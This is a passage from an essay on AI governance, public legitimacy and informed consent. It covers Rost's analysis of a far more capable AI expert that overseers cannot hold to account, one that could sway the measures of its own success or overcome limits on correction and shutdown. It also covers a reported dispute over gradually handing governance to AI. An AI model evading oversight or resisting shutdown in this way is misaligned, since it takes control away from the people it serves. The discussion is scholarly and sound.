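Scoring defendants shows the difficulty. Suppose a court uses a program to help decide which of 1,000 defendants to hold, and 200 of them would commit another crime if released. On a strict setting, the court holds 300 people, including 150 who would not have reoffended (false positives), and releases 50 who do reoffend (false negatives). On a lenient setting, it holds 150 people, including 50 false positives, and releases 100 who reoffend. The strict setting therefore stops 50 more people from reoffending but locks up 100 more who would not have reoffended. People who agree that liberty and safety both matter can still disagree about which setting is better.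 They also have to guess at contested facts, such as what jail does to someone's job, family and mental health.

Stone and Mittelstadt allow for two exceptions. The first is for systems that influence major institutions so much that they belong to what Rawls called the basic structure of society, as Iason Gabriel has argued some now do. The second is for fairly uniform groups, such as the members of one profession, within which shared reasons may go further. Gabriel's argument seems right for a model that a country's schools, courts and hospitals all depend on. Public reasons could then rule out denying someone a fair trial because of a secret calculation, but they wouldn't determine how small the risk of catastrophe must be before a company may release the next version.

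Some followers of Rawls think public reason only has to justify the procedure for making a decision, so people who disagree about the strict setting could still have good reason to accept a vote on it.

### Equal influence

Stone and Mittelstadt see power as a problem because some people decide for others who have no comparable say, not because it restricts people, which any society has to do. Democratic authorisation deals with this inequality by giving citizens equal influence.

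Niko Kolodny and Daniel Viehoff value this equality because it prevents some citizens from being subordinate to others. Thomas Christiano thinks democracy treats people as equals in a way they can see for themselves. Estlund objects that deciding by coin toss is fair too. One answer is that a coin toss treats people equally only by ignoring all their opinions, whereas a vote counts everyone's.

This also helps to explain why people who lose a vote, on a data centre for example, should accept the result. If they ignored it, they would be claiming more say than their neighbours. This is a better reason than Rousseau's, which was that outvoted citizens should conclude that they had been wrong about the common good. That is a lot to ask of people who have just lost a vote.

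Millions of people can't vote on every setting in every program, so they need representatives. Because representatives have more influence than voters, Kolodny argues that they should be answerable to them. Citizens should choose their representatives in free elections, know which policies they are voting for, and be able to contest what the winners do.

Those representatives can then delegate technical work. Stone and Mittelstadt compare this to insurance, where legislators and regulators set capital requirements and forbid discrimination, and insurers calculate premiums within those limits. A legislature could similarly decide how much risk a frontier release may impose, who pays for the damage, and who can order a withdrawal. Engineers would then judge whether Astra meets the limit. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework resembles such a mandate because it gives staff thresholds to apply, but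 OpenAI wrote it for itself.

Central banks show what makes delegation work. Elected politicians hand over monetary policy partly because they are tempted to allow inflation for short-term gain. In return, Rost notes, central bankers publish minutes, testify to legislators, and face replacement through the appointments process. The public notices when prices rise sharply, and legislators can check whether inflation is on target and change the bank's mandate. AI safety is harder to check, because a model with a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disaster each year looks much like one with a 1 in 1,000 chance until a disaster happens.

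Technical questions are also hard to separate from political ones. Choosing a statistical definition of fairness for COMPAS, for example, is a technical task that also changes who stays in jail. One way to tell whether a question is political is to ask whether two engineers with the same evidence could still disagree because they care about different things. If so, the legislature should give them guidance, and the engineers need to be able to explain their decisions to it. Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, people can properly use power on others' behalf, or with their permission, only if they can adequately explain their decisions to those others.

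No real democracy gives everyone equal influence. An AI company can pay lobbyists to visit legislators every week, which a COMPAS defendant can't do. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that legitimacy comes in degrees, and that an imperfect procedure may still provide some. This seems right, though it means that having a statute doesn't settle how much legitimacy a decision has. A statute that companies drafted and nobody else saw before the vote gives them much less authority than one their opponents had a real chance to defeat.

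### Participation and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Decisions have input legitimacy when they reflect what the people want, expressed through participation, and output legitimacy when their results solve the people's problems. Rost cites Scharpf's view that the European Union relies almost entirely on output legitimacy, which leaves it in a weak position when people dispute the results.

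AI companies rely on results even more, because they have no voters. They can point to the programs their models have written and the diseases they hope to cure. These benefits may be large, but they can't give a company advance authority to release a model. When OpenAI decides whether to release a model, the model's benefits are still a forecast, and much of that forecast comes from OpenAI.

Participation matters most after a failure. An elected government whose policy has failed can still point out that people voted for it and can now vote for something else. A company that has justified its power only by its results loses that justification after a disaster, and the public cannot vote its managers out.

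### Which public?

Counting votes equally does not settle who gets to take part. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say, whereas under the all-subjected principle, only the people who have to obey the resulting rules should.

The people a decision affects are usually much the same as the people it binds, but not when the decision concerns a model used worldwide. An American law on releasing frontier models would mainly bind people and companies in the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. If criminals used Astra against a hospital in Nairobi, its release would have badly affected patients whom American law had never governed. Those patients would have a say under the all-affected principle but not under the all-subjected one.

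It is hard to know where to stop when applying the all-affected principle. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, so nobody can draw up the list of voters beforehand. For example, releasing OpenAI's Astra may harm patients in Nairobi, while withholding it may harm people whose software has flaws that Astra would have found. Goodin concluded that including everyone who might be affected would give nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly everything.

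The all-subjected principle gives a clearer list of who must consent, and countries already hold elections on roughly that basis. But it lets a country keep most of the benefits of a technology while sending much of the risk abroad. Its defenders could reply that users everywhere are subject to OpenAI's rules. That would include a programmer in Brazil who has an account, but not the patients in Nairobi, who may never have heard of the company.

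Splitting the decision helps somewhat. Kenya's parliament can decide whether Kenyan hospitals may use Astra, because it can enforce that decision, but it can't stop criminals in other countries from using Astra against those hospitals. Kenyans will face that risk whatever their parliament does, so authorising it on their behalf would take an agreement between governments.

Amodei suggested something similar in a CBS interview in September 2026, quoted in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He spoke of "some kind of joint governance" by democratically elected governments, which he said would take years. He worried that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. His proposal would reduce that danger, but it would leave out people whose governments aren't democratically elected, including 1.4 billion in China, even though they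 are as exposed to a powerful hacking tool as anyone else.

### When the expert is a machine

So far the experts have been people, and delegating to them works because legislators, with some help, can roughly understand what the experts are doing. Rost asks what would happen if the expert were an AI system far more capable than any person or institution overseeing it.

Rost makes the case a favourable one. The system tries to do its job. Its authority covers a limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty, and elected governments keep everything else. People can suspend or dissolve it, and they have to renew its mandate regularly. Rost then tests the arrangement against six requirements, drawn mostly from political theory, and finds trouble with all of them:

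| Requirement | The trouble with a far abler system | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow its reasons well enough to accept or reject them | New political theory |
| Freedom from domination | It could interfere in people's lives at will, even if it never did | New political theory |
| Limited scope | It does other jobs better too, so its mandate keeps growing | Better institutions, such as independent review of its limits |
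| Resilience | Too much depends on a single system | Better institutions, such as several systems that check each other |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its work or be sure that penalties will have any effect | Technical progress, at least in part |
| Correction and shutdown | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is disputed |

Rost calls the first four failures structural, because they come from the gap in ability and would remain however well engineers built the system.

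On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes a system whose reasoning people can't see from one whose reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. Better tools might solve the first problem, but the second would make Rawls's test impossible to meet, because citizens can't endorse reasons they can't understand.

On Raz's theory, people can follow a good adviser without understanding the advice, but they need to check the adviser's record. That record would be hard to check for a system that ran part of the economy, because the system would change so much that nobody could easily tell how things would have gone without it. It might also understand the measures of its success better than its overseers did, and be able to influence those measures.

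The failures would also tend to happen together. Even if a central bank is vague about its reasoning, its governor still has to answer legislators' questions and can lose the job. These checks don't all fail at once because legislators can judge the bank's performance for themselves. If they lost that ability, they couldn't tell whether an explanation was true, whether an answer was adequate, or when to impose a penalty.

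One objection is that Rost has rigged the result by testing a superhuman system against standards designed for people. Rost reasonably replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, with central banks mostly passing on accountability and COMPAS partly failing on legitimacy. A more serious objection is that people may be able to check a system's conclusions even if they can't follow its reasoning, just as someone who could never have found a proof can often verify it line by line. This would help with a question such as whether a country had hidden a missile factory, because inspectors could go and look. It would help much less with deciding how much economic growth to give up for cleaner air, because there is no proof to check.

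The usual argument against rule by algorithm is that it is hard to see how such systems work. In *The threat of algocracy*, Danaher (2016) modelled his version on Estlund's argument against rule by the wise. He considered both resisting and accommodating these systems, and thought neither was likely to work without sacrificing other things people value.

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks this argument is too simple. He argues that secrecy makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. A human official who hides her reasons may be violating such a duty. An algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in that sense, so Volkov concludes that the standards for human rulers apply less strongly to it. He thinks critics of rule by algorithm need a better argument, though he doesn't defend such rule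 himself.

Volkov's point matters less while people own and run the algorithms. If a welfare office can't explain why its software cut someone's benefits, the officials have failed in their duty, whether or not the software has duties too. His challenge is harder to meet when nobody controls the system. Even the argument from equality may not work in that case, because Kolodny and Viehoff object to subordinating some citizens to others, and all the citizens might be equally powerless. But they would have lost the power to govern themselves, and an objection based on that loss doesn't depend on whether the system has duties or whether anyone can inspect how it works.

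### The handover dispute of November 2026

This question became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios reported that many people at Anthropic expected to let AI take over some of humanity's decisions. According to a summary in Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the sources said some employees associated with Amodei agreed that people will hand over authority, and should do so safely instead of struggling to keep it. Critics told Axios that handing over authority could gradually erode human free will. Axios also cited an Anthropic slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval, and it is weak evidence of what Anthropic wants now.

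Amodei answered the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". He wrote that autocrats have claimed for thousands of years to decide better and faster than democracies, and that the argument against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". This is close to Estlund's position that even a better ruler needs a right to rule.

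Amodei thinks automating particular tasks, such as driving cars or designing cancer drugs, is clearly desirable in many cases, but he may want limits on AI building its own successors and on deployments that destroy jobs too quickly. In a follow-up story, reposted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), Axios reported his denial but stood by its account, citing people familiar with discussions at Anthropic who had said that the belief in AI taking over human decisions was common there.

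Some of Amodei's earlier remarks seem to conflict with his post. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* quotes him telling The New York Times in February, about life-critical decisions, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders and would order humans around. Neither remark clearly contradicts the post, since the first could concern a single operation and the second is a prediction, not a recommendation. A podcast interview from February, quoted by Obsolete, is harder to reconcile with the post. Amodei suggested that representative governments could one day contribute to the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do this yet because legislatures are so slow. In November he wrote that nobody should sacrifice legitimacy for efficiency.

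Earlier in the month, Sam Altman had said publicly, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He added that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch".

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he said he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a system a thousand times more capable than they are. He still believed AI could give everyone more agency, though probably only if the whole industry changed course.

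Amodei accused some rival executives, without naming them, of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic. He has a point, since preferring human control doesn't settle which humans should have it or how they would keep it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" in AI safety circles, though he added that not everyone who expects one welcomes it. thezvi finds Amodei's denial consistent with his public record but argues that none of the companies has a workable plan for staying in charge. The only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad is not building superintelligent systems.

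*Obsolete* counters that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else. Amodei could reply that the law allows his company, like most companies, to do research. But legislators passed most of those laws without any idea that a company might try to build something more capable than its overseers, so they can hardly have meant to authorise it.

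Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is also hard to maintain over time, because governing consists largely of tasks. Rost describes how legislators could hand over power without deciding to. A parliament might let an AI system look for tax fraud, then choose which firms to audit, and then draft the tax code, approving each step in a free vote because the previous one had gone well. By the last vote, its members might be relying on the system's own reports to judge how well it was doing.

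## What people must be told and understand

People who give permission for an AI system must understand what they are permitting, whether they are patients choosing how a hospital reads their scans or legislators voting on a system's release. Doctors and medical researchers have the most practice at making sure people understand what they are consenting to, partly because some of their predecessors mistreated patients and research subjects.

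### The elements of informed consent

For most of history, doctors didn't think patients needed to know much. A Hippocratic text quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* advises physicians to "conceal most things from the patient". In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners, and set out ten rules for research that became known as the Nuremberg Code. The first rule calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject has the legal capacity to consent, can choose freely, and knows and understands enough to make a sensible decision.

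Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), pointed out that people use "informed consent" in two senses. In the first, a person authorises a proposal that she understands, without being controlled by anyone else. In the second, somebody has followed an institution's rules, for example by getting a signature. A patient can sign a form she doesn't understand, and a 15-year-old can understand an operation but be too young to give legal consent. An AI company could similarly follow every rule about public consultation without getting anyone's informed permission.

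Medical ethicists usually divide informed consent into disclosure, understanding, voluntariness and competence, and each has a counterpart in a public decision about AI.

Disclosure means that whoever proposes a release publishes everything that could change whether a reasonable person would consent, including the reasons against the release, early enough for people to use it. To show that people understand this information, someone other than the company should test a sample of the people the release will affect and publish the scores.

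A decision is voluntary only if "no" is a real option. A company that has already sold subscriptions to a model for next month leaves the public little room to refuse it. In medicine, competence is mostly about whether a patient can weigh the information, and who speaks for her if she can't. Nearly all adults are competent to hold a view on AI, so in a public decision the harder problem is whether the deciding body has enough time and its own advisers. Someone also has to speak for children, who will live with the results longest.

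Meeting these requirements doesn't turn a vote into consent, but it does mean that the majority voted for what will actually happen.

### What the public knows now

A briefing has to start from what people already know, which surveys rarely measure directly. In a 2026 survey of adults in 37 countries, the share who said they had heard or read "a lot" about AI ranged from more than half in Japan and Germany to 4% in Bangladesh (Pew Research Center, *Who has heard or read a lot about AI*, 2026). In Spain, it was 50% among people with higher incomes and 25% among those with lower incomes. In the United States, it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in June 2025 (Pew Research Center, *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

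People can hear a lot about AI and still be wrong about it. Asked which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% of Americans named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction such as *The Terminator*, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of American adults don't use chatbots. A briefing on a model like Astra would therefore have to begin by explaining that a system that writes poems may also be able to break into a computer.

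The disclosure would also have to cover what readers worry about, which may differ from what the company's safety team worries about. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 64% of them feared that AI would lead to job losses, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. A disclosure that dealt only with hacking would contain little that many of them wanted to know.

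### A disclosure for one release

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that can find unknown security flaws, as Astra can. It might publish a page like this one, in which all the figures are invented:

| Subject | What the page would tell people |
|---|---|
| The decision | Whether the company may sell the model to any adult from 1 March. The national regulator will decide on 1 February. |
| Expected benefits, and who gets them | In a trial at 40 firms, security teams using the model fixed serious flaws in 3 days on average, down from 11. Firms with such teams gain first. A small clinic gains only if its software supplier uses the model. |
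| Known risks | With its safeguards off, the model broke into 31 of 50 practice networks. With them on, testers posing as criminals got dangerous help in 6 of 2,000 attempts. Some junior security jobs will probably disappear, but nobody knows how many. |
| What the tests cannot show | Whether criminals will find tricks that the testers missed, and how well real networks will hold up compared with practice ones. |
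| Alternatives | Sell the model only to security teams that the regulator has checked, wait six months for better safeguards, or never release it. Without a release, some flaws will stay open longer, and a rival may sell something similar anyway. |
| Who profits | The company expects $2 billion in sales in the first year, and its staff own shares. It paid two of the three groups that tested the model. |
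| Withdrawing permission | The regulator can order the company to switch the model off within 24 hours. This will not undo any break-ins that have already happened. |

Six failures in 2,000 sounds like very few, so the page should also say that at the same rate, a million such attempts a month would give criminals 3,000 successes. The row on alternatives also needs careful checking, because a company that wants to release a model has a strong incentive to make the other options look hopeless. If it claims that a rival will soon sell something similar, it should name the rival and give its evidence.

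Companies already publish some of this, especially the benefits. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) reports that security teams using its model Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that the World Health Organization's Africa office now writes its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. These are specific claims that outsiders could check. Someone deciding on a release would also want to know how many of those flaws have been fixed, and how many flaws attackers have found with similar tools.

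### Checking that people understood

Doctors who find that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should at least try to explain it again, even if the first explanation was excellent. Some philosophers reply that a fair chance to understand is enough, and that a patient who ignores a clear explanation is responsible for not understanding it. This view is more plausible when a doctor spends half an hour with one patient than when a company puts a 200-page report on its website for the public to read.

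A short test would show whether the disclosure had worked. An independent body could give the page to a random sample of adults and then ask six questions, each with four possible answers:

1. Who decides whether the company may sell the model?
2. Who could the model harm?
3. How often did testers get past the safeguards?
4. What could the tests not show?
5. What is one disadvantage of not releasing the model?
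6. If the regulator withdraws permission after a year, which harms will remain?

A sensible pass mark would be five out of six, including a correct answer to the second question, because anyone who thinks the model can harm only its users has missed the main reason for asking the public. Someone guessing at random would pass once in 256 tries, compared with about once in 11 if the questions were true or false.

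The body would also have to decide how many people need to pass. Eighty per cent might be reasonable, but that figure can't be derived from any theory. Faden and Beauchamp asked for substantial understanding rather than complete understanding, which people rarely have.

The pattern of wrong answers helps show why people misunderstood. If most people miss the same question, the page probably explains that point badly. If older people or people who don't use chatbots do much worse than everyone else, the writers have assumed knowledge those readers lack.

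The worst failure shows up when the body compares the answers with people's opinions. Suppose 700 people in a sample of 1,000 favour the release, but only 400 of the 1,000 pass the test, and 180 of those are in favour. The company could truthfully announce 70% support even though most of the people who understood the proposal opposed it. (Those who passed may differ in other ways, such as education, so the body should explain the proposal again to those who failed and see whether they change their minds.)

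People who fail a test on AI should keep their vote. American states once used literacy tests to stop Black citizens from voting, and a test on AI could also shut out people with less schooling. A low pass rate is a reason to rewrite the page and postpone the decision.

### Risks that nobody can name yet

Van de Poel doubted that people could give informed consent to a new technology when some of its risks are still unknown. A year later, in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, he and two colleagues were more hopeful (Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn, 2016). They studied nanomaterials, which are engineered at a tiny scale and have uncertain health effects, and argued that uncertainty is no reason in principle to give up on consent. Many drugs turn out to have unexpected side effects after they go on sale, and volunteers in drug trials face even more uncertainty. Doctors and researchers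 can deal with this by talking openly about what they don't know.

An AI company could do the same, but it would have to be careful with reassuring test results. A safeguard that fails against 3 in every 1,000 attacks on average would still have about a 5% chance of stopping all 1,000 attacks in a test. Even this calculation covers only the kinds of attack that the testers thought of.

Being frank about unknown risks helps people decide whether to take a chance, but it shouldn't give a company permission for whatever happens next. The public could instead agree to a limited trial, for example with 10,000 customers for three months. The company would then have to report its findings and ask again. Medical researchers do something similar when they tell volunteers about important new findings and ask whether they want to continue.

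A limited trial works less well for dangers that appear only when millions of people use a model, or that take years to develop. The company can only admit that those dangers are unknown, and some people will reasonably say no for that reason.

### Information that companies withhold

Some information would be dangerous to publish, such as a list of previously unknown software flaws that a model can exploit. Security researchers who find a flaw often tell the software's maker privately and give it a deadline, commonly 90 days, before they publish the details. The public needs to know that a model can break into a hospital's computers, how often it succeeds, and whether anyone is fixing the problem, but it doesn't need instructions for the attack.

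Commercial secrets deserve less protection. Northpointe had a business reason to keep the workings of COMPAS secret from competitors, but that is a poor reason to keep them from a defendant who might go to jail because of its score.

An inspector whom the company neither chooses nor pays could read the complete file and report whether the public page omits anything that would change a reasonable reader's mind. If it does, and publishing the missing fact would be too dangerous, the public can't give informed consent to that part of the release. Elected representatives with access to secret documents would have to decide whether to allow that part, and later explain their decision as fully as they safely could.

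People also need to see the inspector's conclusion in full. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. A company that quoted only the part about low risk would mislead its readers, even though the quote was accurate.

### Why more disclosure may not help

The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2001) argued in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* that people consent to an action under a particular description. Their consent doesn't automatically extend to the action's consequences or to details that nobody mentioned. For instance, someone who agrees to a genetic test hasn't agreed to receive bad news if nobody explained what a positive result would mean. Similarly, people who approve the release of "a coding assistant" haven't approved a tool for breaking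 into networks, even if both descriptions fit the same model.

O'Neill thought that trying to describe everything to people would fail, because they have limited time and can take in only so much. Even readers with scientific training struggle with the amount of information they now get, and there is already more fine print than anyone has time to read. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, she added that openness can give people more information than they can sort or assess, and that reducing deception would do more for trust than reducing secrecy.

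O'Neill's aim is well-placed trust, which means trusting people who deserve it and distrusting those who don't. A 300-page safety report can work against this if its length impresses readers who can't judge its contents. A careless company could then gain as much trust as a careful one.

A company that wanted to publish very little could also use her argument as an excuse. Long reports are useful to rival engineers, journalists and campaigners, who can find the mistakes and tell everyone else. The company should therefore publish the single page and the full file, and show where in the file to find the evidence for each claim.

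Readers also need a way to judge the people who did the checking. If a testing group had approved ten earlier models and three of them had led to serious break-ins, most people would learn more from that record than from another hundred pages of test results.

### Unequal relationships

Someone may understand a disclosure perfectly but be in no position to think it over. Spruit and colleagues argue that valid consent depends on how much room a person has to reflect, which depends on the relationship between whoever creates a risk and whoever bears it. The influences they identify are dependency, personal proximity and shared interests.

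Dependency is easiest to see at work. If a manager hands a warehouse worker a page about new tracking software at the start of her shift and waits for her to sign it, she may understand every word and still feel unable to refuse, even if nobody threatens her. She would have more room to reflect if she could take the page home, discuss it with a union representative and give her answer to someone other than her manager. Medical patients can face similar pressure. Spruit and colleagues cite evidence that expectations about gender roles have influenced some women to consent to gynaecological procedures they didn't really agree with.

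Talking in person helps because a doctor can see when a patient looks puzzled, and the patient can ask questions. Someone reading an AI company's website usually can't ask questions, so the company should provide a person to answer them. But talking in person can also make refusal harder, since many people find it awkward to say no to a doctor they like.

Doctors and patients usually share an interest in the patient getting better, but few Americans think AI developers represent their interests. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in which only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development, and 47% thought they were not. This is a good reason not to let a company write the only briefing on its own product.

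Spruit and colleagues acknowledge that better conditions for reflection can't make up for having no choice, so such conditions would do little for a defendant scored by COMPAS.

### When experts disagree

Much of what people would want to know before a release is about the future, and informed people disagree about that. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of the Anthropic staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. For example, about a quarter of each thought it could already design, run and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*.

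The August 2026 surveys of 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff differed in ways that affect the comparison. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers excluded those answers, as *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026) explains. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option. Counting the "don't knows" would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. In a repeat survey of 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

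Experience with AI explains part of the gap. TecnoAndroid reports that the researchers listed eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do them. 56% of Americans who regularly use AI at work expected it to manage at least seven by 2030, compared with 28% of Americans who had never used it and 96% of Anthropic's staff. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out that staff also often try models before release. But they work for a company that gains when people expect a lot from AI, and people who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to apply for jobs there.

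The staff are probably closer to the truth about how fast AI is progressing. In the Quinnipiac poll, 51% of Americans said AI was advancing faster than they had expected, which suggests the public has underestimated its pace.

Anthropic's staff expect, on average, that AI will be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while American workers expect 28%. This gap matters for consent because someone who approves of AI development expecting the lower figure hasn't knowingly accepted the higher one. The people briefing her could give her both forecasts and ask whether she would still approve under each. If she would approve under both, she can consent without knowing which is right.

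Inviting more AI experts to write the briefing wouldn't necessarily make it fairer. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described surveys in which AI experts were far more optimistic than the public. A panel of only AI experts would probably produce an optimistic briefing, even if every member was honest.

Averaging the experts' estimates can also mislead. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a release will cause a major power cut at 1%, and five put it at 20%. The average is 10.5%, which none of them believes. A fair briefing would give both estimates, the reasons for each, and any evidence that would change the reviewers' minds. If nine reviewers said 1% and one said 20%, the briefing should still include the higher estimate, but say that only one reviewer holds it. Each side should check the account of its own view before publication. Organisers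 of deliberative polls similarly ask people with opposing views to review their briefing materials.

Reviewers who gave the same estimate of the risk could still disagree about whether it was worth taking. The briefing should explain what each of them cares about and let the public or its representatives decide whether to take it.

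## Whether persuasion can stand in for informed consent

Helping people understand a decision takes time, and they may still say no. A company or government that is sure it is right may prefer to win the public over with a campaign. In the first half of the twentieth century, some Americans came to think that a skilled persuader could produce consent almost on demand.

### Manufacturing consent

The journalist Walter Lippmann made the idea famous in *Public Opinion* (Lippmann, 1922), which described the "manufacture of consent" as an old art that had improved enormously because its practitioners now relied on psychological research instead of rules of thumb. He had seen governments manage public opinion in the First World War, when no army command dared to publish a candid account of its losses. France never published its casualty lists, and Britain, Germany and the United States spread theirs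 over long periods so that nobody could picture the total.

Lippmann thought leaders had similar advantages in peacetime. They keep the documents and attend the important meetings, so they choose which facts other people hear. He wrote that "every leader is in some degree a propagandist". Wise leaders also consult people, partly to "make them feel that they have freely willed the result". He thought these consultations always involved some illusion, because many people agree without the time or background to understand the choices. He added that leaders have the most freedom when a policy's effects are distant, hidden or delayed. AI fits this description well, since a release may bring a useful product this week and a disaster in three years.

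Schudson (2008), in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat*, shows that many later scholars misread Lippmann as an enemy of democracy. Lippmann wanted experts to give elected officials accurate facts and to stay out of policy. He also didn't think ordinary people were stupid, only that everyone is an outsider to most of modern life. An engineer at OpenAI, for example, would be as lost running a hospital ward as a nurse would be training a model.

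Edward Bernays, a founder of the public relations profession, was much more enthusiastic. In *The Engineering of Consent* (1947) he called the use of scientific methods to win support for a program "the very essence of the democratic process". The engineer of consent sets a budget, studies what moves the public (including motives people aren't aware of), and chooses themes to match. He then recruits local leaders and stages events that newspapers will report. Bernays wanted people to understand as much as possible, but he thought a leader often couldn't wait for that, partly because he believed the average American adult had only six years of schooling. The 1940 census had put the median at 8.6 years, and Bernays had some reason to underrate the public, since he made his living by leading it.

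Bernays admitted that demagogues could use his methods just as successfully. His main safeguard was the public relations adviser's conscience, which should lead him to turn down clients he considers antisocial. In *Manipulating Public Opinion* (1928), he had openly called the practice manipulation and argued that a manipulator who teaches the public how to ask for what it wants protects it from his own possible aggressiveness. These safeguards fail when the persuader is sincere and wrong. An adviser who believes that a new model will cure cancer can promote it with a clear conscience, whatever the public would have said if it had known more.

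The word "engineering" also hides the need for permission. A bridge builder doesn't need permission from the steel, and if the steel bends, he tries another design. An engineer of consent likewise treats a public refusal as a technical problem. Bernays allowed that research might lead a client to change its goals, but he left that decision to the client.

The philosopher John Dewey had answered Lippmann two decades earlier, though Schudson points out that the two never really debated. Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably, and Lippmann never replied to his criticisms. In lectures in 1926, Dewey argued that experts can't know what the public needs unless the public tells them, just as a shoemaker who knows best how to fix a shoe still needs the wearer to say where it pinches. He thought that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with interests of their own. Dewey valued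 voting largely because people have to argue with one another before they vote, and he thought the public's main problem was to improve the conditions of debate and persuasion.

Dewey wanted persuasion to run in both directions, and his point applies to many uses of AI. A warehouse worker whose employer tracks her speed knows things about the tracking software that its designers don't. His point applies less to dangers that nobody has experienced yet. Hospital patients can't report how OpenAI's hacking-capable model Astra harms them until criminals have used it, which is too late to prevent that harm.

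### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Faden and Beauchamp, whose account of informed consent is used throughout medical ethics, placed kinds of influence on a scale by how much they control a person. Persuasion is at one end, where the persuader offers reasons and the other person freely accepts them as her own. Coercion is at the other end, where someone makes a credible threat of harm so severe that she can't resist it. Manipulation covers everything in between, from influence that leaves a person substantially free to influence that is nearly as controlling as a threat.

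Most disputes about AI campaigns concern this middle ground, because companies rarely threaten anyone. Medical researchers have had the same difficulty. *Manipulation in the Enrollment of Research Participants* (Mandava and Millum, 2013) says that discussion of improper influence on volunteers had focused on coercion and undue inducement (offers that are too tempting). A recruiter can avoid both and still manipulate people into a trial.

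Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. One account is that the manipulator tricks people into a mistake. A company might tell legislators that outside testers found no serious problems, without mentioning that it had stopped the tests after two days. The statement would be true, but the legislators would draw a false conclusion. Framing is a harder case. "The safeguards stopped 99.7% of attacks" and "three attacks in every thousand got through" describe the same result, but the first sounds safer. A company that wants to avoid suspicion can print both.

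On another account, manipulation bypasses people's judgement. Suppose officials tick the box "I support using AI to assess benefit claims" in advance on a government consultation website, because they know many visitors will leave it ticked. Nobody has lied, but the resulting support reflects little thought. Not every appeal to emotion bypasses judgement in this way. A photograph of a woman whose tumour a model detected can help people grasp a real benefit, and one of a darkened hospital can help them grasp a real risk. The woman's photograph would be manipulative if the model had nothing to do with her diagnosis.

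Pressure is the remaining candidate. Suppose a company planning a data centre sponsors the town's youth football league, and hints to parents who intend to speak at the hearing that it may have to review the sponsorship. The parents understand the situation, so the company has neither tricked them nor bypassed their judgement. But the hint gives them no information about whether the data centre is a good idea. An offer to pay for noise barriers is different, because it changes the project they are judging.

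Since each account misses some cases, anyone checking a campaign should look for all three faults.

### Why persuasion deserves a defence

Persuasion does not by itself invalidate consent. Elections confer authority even though candidates spend months trying to change voters' minds, and campaigners spent decades persuading people to give women the vote. Without persuasion, people would keep whatever beliefs they already had about AI, many of them from films and headlines. Companies would also lose little if they and their critics had to stay silent, since they could keep releasing models.

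When someone changes their mind for good reasons, the new opinion is still their own. Suppose a nurse opposes software that reads scans. Her hospital shows her a trial in which the software caught 12 tumours that radiologists had missed and raised 30 false alarms, and she changes her mind after studying it. The hospital influenced her, but it did so with relevant evidence, and her new opinion is better supported than her old one. Showing her the trial would have respected her judgement just as much if she had concluded that 30 false alarms were too many.

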